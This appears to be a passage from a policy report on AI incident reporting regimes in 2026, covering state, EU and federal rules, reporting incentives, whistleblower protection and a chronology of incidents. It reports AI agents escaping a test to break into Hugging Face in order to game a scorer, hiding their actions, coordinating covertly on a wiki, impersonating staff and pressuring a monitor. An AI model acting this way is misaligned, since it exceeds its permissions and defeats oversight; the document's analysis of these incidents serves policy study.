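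4. The board has one business day to inform the SEC, and must send the auditor a copy of its notice.
5. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor must give the SEC its own report within another business day. It may resign instead, but it still has to send the report.

The company gets the first chance to disclose the problem, and the auditor learns whether it has done so. The company can't avoid the auditor's report by dismissing the auditor at the last step, because the report is already due. The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports. Under the 2026 agreements, by contrast, an evaluator who finds something alarming has at best a right to publish parts of it, and usually has to settle what counts as confidential first.

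An AI version would need a different trigger. Alder has probably broken no law, and its near miss does not affect its accounts, so an auditor bound by a copy of section 10A would have nothing to report. The duty would have to begin with a danger, such as a control incident that the developer has failed to fix or report within a set time. If the threshold were low, employees who expected every conversation with an auditor to reach the regulator would say less. The securities rule limits this problem by having auditors take most findings to management first and go outside the company only when it fails to act. Under that arrangement, Alder could have kept the matter inside the company by closing the opening in the proxy, and Birch would still not have heard about it.

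## Direct reports to government, from companies and from employees

An auditor can advise Alder to close the opening in its proxy, but a government can order Alder to close it and warn every other company that runs the same software. To do either, the government first has to be told about the opening. By the end of 2026, the law required developers to report some incidents, mostly ones in which people had already been harmed.

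### What three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. The EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, adds detail to the AI Act's reporting duty.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
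| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
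| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office, DIGIT | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
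| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality and publication | Reports are exempt from public records requests. The state publishes anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Broadly as in California | Officials must protect trade secrets. No routine publication of reports |

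California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Alder's near miss would trigger none of these duties.

Much more serious events can also fall outside the reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), California officials said the attack didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI did notify EU authorities. This is probably because the EU's code covers cyberattacks, whereas in California a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. California's deception trigger might have applied, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done over the summer, according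 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But that trigger also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement.

Few other reports under these laws are publicly known. Confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether developers file hardly any or officials are keeping them private. California's first summary should give some indication.

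The deadlines also do little about slow detection, because they start only when the developer notices something. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. According to other reports, detection took 72 days. Even if the tip had been a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have allowed Anthropic 75 days from the tip to the report, and a company with worse monitoring could have taken longer.

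Developers also can't see or report incidents that happen on other people's computers once they release a model for anyone to download. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the RAISE Act covers developers based on how much money and computing power they use for training. They would extend reporting to the companies that deploy models, and judge risk partly by how much autonomy a system has and which tools it can use.

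The EU is preparing a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to run critical infrastructure, under Article 73 of the AI Act. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidelines for assuming that a single system causes each incident. In Germany's fuel market, for instance, pricing programs pushed up prices by reacting to each other, so no single program was responsible. The draft also gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents. California's emergency office, by contrast, must accept reports from the public as well as from developers.

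### The US federal process

US federal law had no comparable duty when CNA reviewed it in September 2026. Listed companies had to tell investors about material cyber incidents, and every state had rules on leaks of personal data. But a developer that saw alarming behaviour in a test might not have had to report it to anyone.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Hoefer recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

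The next day, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this was the task force's first action and that the visa applications prompted it. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

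*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October. The task force also put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Two days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due in early February 2027, 120 days after its creation.

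Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, wants candid conversations with developers and wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, his deputy Scott Kupor said that companies must notify the government of problems and that officials would not simply wait for companies to say they had done their work. Candid conversation and policing are hard to combine, and US aviation separated them in 1976 by having pilots' reports go to NASA instead of the regulator.

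By November the administration was relying more on encouragement. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards for developers. The task force also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Accounts of that meeting differ on who would get legal relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. Relief for a hospital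 that an agent broke into would make the hospital more willing to report, but it would not protect the agent's developer.

Most recently, the companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones the article lists is about reporting incidents to the government.

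Congress could still require companies to report. CNA mentions a federal bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. California is also planning further legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November, to fill what it sees as a federal gap, the state recommended safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

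### Control incidents and near misses, as the agencies define them

The most detailed federal document is a set of ten voluntary practices, meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity, published it on 16 October.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions of a control incident and a control near miss. A control incident requires significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that breach explicit or implicit limits. Those limits must serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss must have presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

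Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident has the AI system as its source and need not affect anyone outside the company. This makes the definition much broader than those in the state laws, and it covers what Alder's agent did. If a guard on the proxy had stopped the agent at the last moment, the event would have been only a control near miss.

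"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose Alder's agent had read a web page with hidden text telling it to visit the outside site (prompt injection). The agencies would treat the visit as instructed, so it would not count as a control incident. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ, and filtering out hidden instructions does little about an agent that looks for ways out on its own. But engineers often can't tell which happened until they investigate, so a reporting process would have to accept incidents before anyone has classified them.

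Most of the ten practices come into play before anyone writes a report. Developers should limit what an agent can reach, watch it at several levels, and plant traps that reveal when it has left its bounds. After an incident they should keep the model's weights, logs and rejected actions, rebuild from clean copies, and test that the new controls would have caught the problem. The last three practices cover reporting:

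- tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders;
- meet all legal duties to report, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to the NSA and to NIST's AI centre, known as CAISSI;
- tell the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The voluntary reports should explain what the agent did and why, and which systems it compromised. Birch would need that kind of detail, but the practices include no way for Birch to get it from the government. They do recommend sharing lessons with others in the supply chain, which could include the proxy's maker.

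TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* argues that the NIST document neglects victims. The writer, an executive at a company that sells security services, estimates that about half of the known cases reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing the agent. They need advice on their own logs and on the credentials that agents use. The writer has a commercial interest, but the gap is real, since a victim may see only strange traffic and not know that an AI system caused it.

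MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to revise its general guide to incident response, possibly with one part on cybersecurity and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST would also examine what technical evidence companies should share. For now, according to National Law Review, courts and insurers are likely to use the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so ignoring them could become expensive even without a fine.

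### When reporting pays

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) studied how to make people report their own violations. Suppose Alder must legally report an incident. The fine for hiding it is $1 million, and the state has a 10% chance of finding out. Hiding it then costs Alder $100,000 on average. If Alder's sole aim is to minimise its costs, it will report the incident only if doing so costs less than $100,000, including legal advice, any fine and any lawsuits that follow.

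The exact limit is slightly different, because people may also sue if the state discovers the incident. Let F be the fine for hiding an incident, r the fine for a company that reports, p the chance of discovery, and S the cost of lawsuits once the facts are known. Leaving out the other costs of reporting, Alder reports if

r + S < p(F + S)

which is the same as

r < pF − (1 − p)S

If there are no lawsuits, Alder will report as long as the fine it would still pay is below $100,000. If lawsuits would cost $50,000, it will report only if the fine is below $55,000. If they would cost more than about $111,000, Alder stays silent even if those who report pay no fine.

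For a severe incident, lawsuits could cost far more than the fine. Suppose they would cost $20 million and companies that report pay no fine. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, Alder reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 95% (20/21). If Alder has worldwide sales of $20 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% is $600 million, and Alder reports if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 3.2% (20/620). The calculation treats the maximum as the likely fine, which overstates the incentive to report under both laws.

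Real companies have reasons to report incidents besides avoiding fines. Anthropic reported the visa applications when no law set a fine for concealing them. Being caught in a cover-up may damage trust in a company more than the incident itself, and managers may worry about their own liability. Outside researchers can also make silence riskier. CNA notes that developers disclosed several of the 2026 incidents only after independent researchers had found them.

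### Safe harbors, and what they cost

Kaplow and Shavell's solution is for a company that reports an incident to pay slightly less than it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. If Alder faced no lawsuits, a fine of $99,000 would be low enough for it to report. An incident would still cost it almost as much as before, so it would have nearly the same reason to prevent one. The state could also concentrate its investigations on companies that had not reported, and start limiting the harm sooner.

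This works only while the threat of discovery remains. If officials get used to receiving reports and stop looking for hidden incidents, the chance of discovery might fall from 10% to 2%. Alder would then accept a fine of no more than $20,000.

A safe harbor can do more than lower a fine. The table compares four arrangements and assumes that lawsuits would cost Alder $200,000 if the facts came out. It also assumes that Alder could spend $8,000 a year on a precaution that reduces the yearly chance of an incident by ten percentage points, and that Alder counts only fines and lawsuits.

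| What a company that reports gets | Cost if Alder reports | Average cost if it stays silent | Does it report? | Does it pay for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine, but people can sue using the report | $200,000 | $120,000 | No | Yes |
| No fine, and nobody can use the report in court | $20,000 | $120,000 | Yes | No |
| No fine, and nobody can sue | 0 | $120,000 | Yes | No |
| A fine of $99,000, and nobody can use the report in court | $119,000 | $120,000 | Yes | Yes |

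In the second and fourth rows, injured people again have a 10% chance of discovering the facts without the report, and they can still sue if they do. The precaution saves Alder a tenth of what an incident costs it, which is $12,000 in the first row but only $2,000 in the second. In the last row, Alder reports and still has a reason to be careful.

Under the last arrangement, the state has the evidence on file, but nine times out of ten the injured people never get it. They would have been no better off if Alder had stayed silent, but an official who knows who hurt them and can't say so is in a difficult position. The federal practices avoid this by asking developers to notify affected parties. Those parties may then sue, so a developer that follows the practices gives up much of the protection.

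Immunity is easier to justify for reports of near misses than for reports of accidents, because a near miss leaves no victims to compensate and the expected penalty is usually close to zero already. Promising not to punish the reporter therefore weakens deterrence only slightly. The aviation system follows the same logic by excluding accidents and crimes from its promise of immunity.

### What GovAI recommends

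GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, published its brief before the federal process began. It argues that the existing duties let serious failures go unreported and that even a reported failure may teach other developers nothing. It makes seven recommendations:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
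3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to establish which agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must keep;
6. try out safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Under the first two, a regulator would hear about Alder's agent. Only the last would help Birch. The third responds to the Hugging Face case, where the outside investigations were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions unanswered. The EU law that prompted OpenAI's notification doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn.

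The fifth recommendation matters because a report that arrives on time is of little use if nobody kept the records needed to reconstruct what happened. Even good records may not be enough. Matias and Zhang argue that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that science has no reliable method for minimising this. An investigator would therefore have to compare a model's account of its own actions with logs that the model can't alter.

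### Lawsuits, overload and weak agencies

The most common objection to candid reports is that they make good evidence against the company. Hoefer notes that a useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to prove. Eight US states have already sued OpenAI over its claims about ChatGPT's safety, in lawsuits filed on 14 October, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A report to the federal task force might also reach prosecutors. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will organise criminal and civil enforcement and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

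Developers can't be sure what they would be liable for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts say US law may not cover agents that act without instructions. That uncertainty is likely to make a company's lawyers cautious. National Law Review points out that the federal practices don't address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate. That protects the company, but a document written to qualify for privilege may be less useful to engineers elsewhere.

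Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes that a federal programme can protect cybersecurity information from disclosure when companies voluntarily submit it to CISA. Under the new practices, however, AI-specific reports go to the NSA and CAISSI. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was also due to expire in December 2026.

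Overload is a weaker objection, at least at present. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and its author's own tally is over 80. Even the higher figure is about 20 a month, while NASA handles more than 8,000 aviation reports a month. Undisclosed cases would add to the total, and a duty that covered every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file could produce thousands of reports. The number therefore depends on how reportable events are defined. The definition of a control incident includes the word "significant" and that of a near miss includes "reasonably foreseeable". Both terms exclude some trivial events, though companies will interpret them differently.

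Government capacity is a more serious worry. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make critical infrastructure operators report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed the detailed rule in 2024, missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House a year later. It was still under review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Many companies had complained about the burden, unclear definitions and overlap with other reporting rules. If an AI rule also took four years, developers would release several generations of models before it was ready.

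The receiving agency's independence also matters. CAISI is well suited to receive voluntary reports because its parent agency, NIST, sets standards and doesn't punish anyone. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), based on Associated Press reporting, says that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers may tell a technical agency less if they expect the details to reach politicians who set policy for their industry.

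These weaknesses are a reason to start with a small staff that can follow up reports and pass warnings on, but not to let each developer decide whether to report near misses. In September, OpenAI began to publish reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier chosen not to disclose an episode involving its agents and a German wiki. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That judgement may have been reasonable, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it at the time.

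### Employees who know first

A company's duty to report usually starts when the company learns of a problem, which may be weeks after an employee does. Employees also raise the chance of discovery. Suppose 20 people at Alder know about a hidden incident and each has a 2% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one tells them is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). Combined with the original 10%, this raises the chance of discovery to about 40% and the expected fine for silence from $100,000 to $400,000, so Alder has more reason to report the incident first. If fear reduces each person's chance of telling to 0.2%, the chance of discovery falls to about 14%.

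SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who can investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

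Alder's tester probably has the kind of job the act covers, but one visit to an outside website is hardly a specific and substantial danger of mass casualties. She may need to compare several similar events before she can argue that such a danger exists, and the act doesn't protect her for discussing them with a friend at Birch. Birch's contractor has even less protection, because California's new rules cover only employees.

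The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects a wider group of people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. An employer that dismisses a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason. The AI Office also runs a confidential reporting tool. But the directive protects only reports of actual or suspected breaches of the law, and an event like Alder's may not break any law.

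The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would come closer to covering both of them. It would protect employees and contractors who tell a regulator, Congress or their superiors about a violation, a security weakness or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Victims of retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers couldn't use contracts to waive these rights. A single near miss might still not count as a "substantial" danger. A confidential body with a broad remit would do more than any of these laws for people who learn of small events that might be part of a pattern.

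### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has an internal reporting channel of the kind SB 53 requires. Its published policy on raising concerns includes a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Whether people use such a channel depends on what they think will happen to them if they do, and a dispute in October 2026 may have affected those expectations at OpenAI.

Around the start of the month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, one of the two outside organisations that examined it.

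In Korbak's account, reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. All three researchers called the stated reasons a pretext or warned that the dismissals would frighten their colleagues.

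OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes. OpenAI also agreed with the letter's recommendations on outside evaluators and on keeping models open to monitoring. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI said that the misconduct went further.

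Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have privacy reasons for not giving details. OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was also unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

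The dispute affects other staff whichever side is right. Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups, according to CNBC (2026). This is a second-hand account from one side of the dispute. But employees who can't tell what the three did wrong don't know which conversations are safe, and the simplest way for them to avoid trouble is to avoid all such conversations.

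California's law would only partly help the three. If Korbak could show that his internal warnings concerned a catastrophic risk and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. Conversations with METR are harder to protect, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. A developer that hosts outside evaluators could protect these conversations itself by stating in writing what its staff may tell the evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

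## How the incidents of 2026 became known

The Hugging Face attack, which two of the dismissed researchers had helped investigate, is the best-documented AI incident of 2026. The two companies, officials in Europe and California, and a team of outside investigators all handled information about it, so it shows what each channel could add.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but some gained it on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

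Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried it out from start to finish. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the incident to law enforcement, but didn't know which model was responsible. Other companies could learn from this that such attacks were now possible, but nobody knew whose agents to stop. The agents were still running, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

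OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems, which it didn't at first connect with the breach. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and called Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the next day.

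The two companies made the match by comparing evidence without a regulator or an intermediary. The victim was a technology company with detailed logs and staff who could interpret them, which made this easier.

OpenAI had also used another channel two weeks earlier. On 6 July, one day after opening a security incident, it told JFrog about a flaw in the JFrog software that its agents had exploited. The report was quick, but it concerned the software, and the agents' behaviour was a separate finding. Within days, the agents were exploiting another flaw in the same product.

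### What officials and outside investigators added

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, as GovAI notes, but the date of the notification isn't public. California did not require a report, as a state official told a hearing on 10 August. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation, according to Mission Local. None of this gave the public new facts about what had happened, though EU officials may have learned more than OpenAI published.

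On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

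In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later found that the agents could already produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they feared that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer apparently did not check for this. Hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive for the attack.

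The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They first received about 285 transcripts of agents' work. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a set of 1,196. They interviewed nine researchers but couldn't run the main model involved. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running that model and searching the training data.

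OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions, but disclosed that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because it would not need an invitation.

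The biggest gap concerns what OpenAI knew before the attack. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline after finding that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the software. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

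The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI has conceded that some early signs could have triggered a faster response, but its August report did not explain why the warning never reached them. Forlini notes that the report also left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

### Dates for seven incidents

The table compares the breach with six other incidents. "Unknown" means that none of the accounts cited here gives the date.

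| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer or tester | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | EU: unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim, then the developer |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Began by May | Unknown, but weeks before publication | Unknown | EU: unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
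| Three breaches during tests involving the contractor Irregular (Anthropic) | From April | Apparently 23 July | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | The developer |
| Hacking attempts during a UK government test (Anthropic's model) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The tester was a government body | 4 August | The tester |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Unknown | 8 October | 8 October | By 9 October | The developer |
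| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | Early October | By 9 October | The developer |
| Probing of Epoch AI's website (Trajectory Labs) | October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently 13 November | The tester and the victim |

The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In the visa and police cases, the affected party was itself a public authority, so one notice informed both the affected party and the government.

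OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki over two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers found the posts, and the European Commission won't say when it received OpenAI's report. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI officials had known about the posts for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

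The last case began when Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for non-existent answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Neely reports that both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no law required it. Trajectory admitted that there was a gap in its oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before testing, monitor the test and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That pressure exists only when the affected party knows what happened and is free to talk about it.

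### Slow to detect or slow to tell

Reporting deadlines start only when a developer notices an incident, so the next table separates the time taken to detect each incident from the time taken to disclose it, where the dates allow. It measures from the first event to the first public account by anyone, except in the Hugging Face row, which uses OpenAI's own disclosure. Where only the month is known, it gives a range.

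| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to publication | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | 84–113 days | 7 days | 91–120 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | Less than three weeks | About 80–90 days |
| Visa applications | Unknown | Unknown | About 130–160 days |
| German wiki | Unknown | Weeks | At least 96 days |
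| Epoch AI's website | Unknown | Unknown | 13–43 days |

In the three cases with both figures, most of the delay came before detection. If Anthropic had announced the three breaches on the day it apparently discovered them, the delay would have been only 6–8% shorter. Better monitoring could have saved months. The wiki case is different because OpenAI knew about it for weeks and chose to wait. A deadline would have helped there if the law covered an incident with no obvious injury or damage.

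"Discovery" is also ambiguous when people in a company know different things. The nine-day figure for Hugging Face counts up to the date when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. OpenAI took 55 days if the count starts on 26 May, around when an internal team first saw the message board. For most of that time, somebody at the company had already noticed something important, so part of the apparent delay in detection was due to slow communication between colleagues.

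A duty to report near misses and contained incidents could have revealed that problem earlier. If such a duty had applied to what OpenAI found on 5 July, a 72-hour deadline, as in New York's law, would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even a report within 72 hours would have helped only if an official had read it promptly and asked whether it was safe to resume the tests.

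### What a contractor can know and may say

A contractor that tests several developers' models is well placed to notice a fault they share. Irregular, a security company, was involved in the tests in which Anthropic's models accessed the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that gave the models internet access, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. The models had been told that they were in a closed simulation, and mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

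On 10 August, members of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic about the tests. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained that its reply hadn't answered their question about whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether Irregular missed the breaches, noticed them and told Anthropic, or never had the logs.

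Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face breach. This doesn't show that the same fault affected both developers, but a contractor with several clients could check whether it did.

Suppose a contractor sets up the same faulty test environment for four developers, and each has a 20% chance of noticing the fault within a month. If the developers don't share what they learn, each has only its own 20% chance of finding out. If any developer that notices tells the contractor, and the contractor is allowed to warn the others and does, there is a 59% chance that all four will know (1 − 0.8⁴).

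Whether Irregular could give such a warning depends on its contracts, which aren't public. A contract like that of Birch's contractor would forbid it. A testing company also has reason to stay silent because it needs developers' business and, if it configured the environment, would be reporting its own mistake. A developer could remove the contractual obstacle by agreeing in advance that its testers may warn other clients about faults in shared tools without naming the developer, but the testers would still have reason not to admit their own errors.

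A public body that tests models has more freedom to disclose incidents. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. In the worst case, according to the August letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

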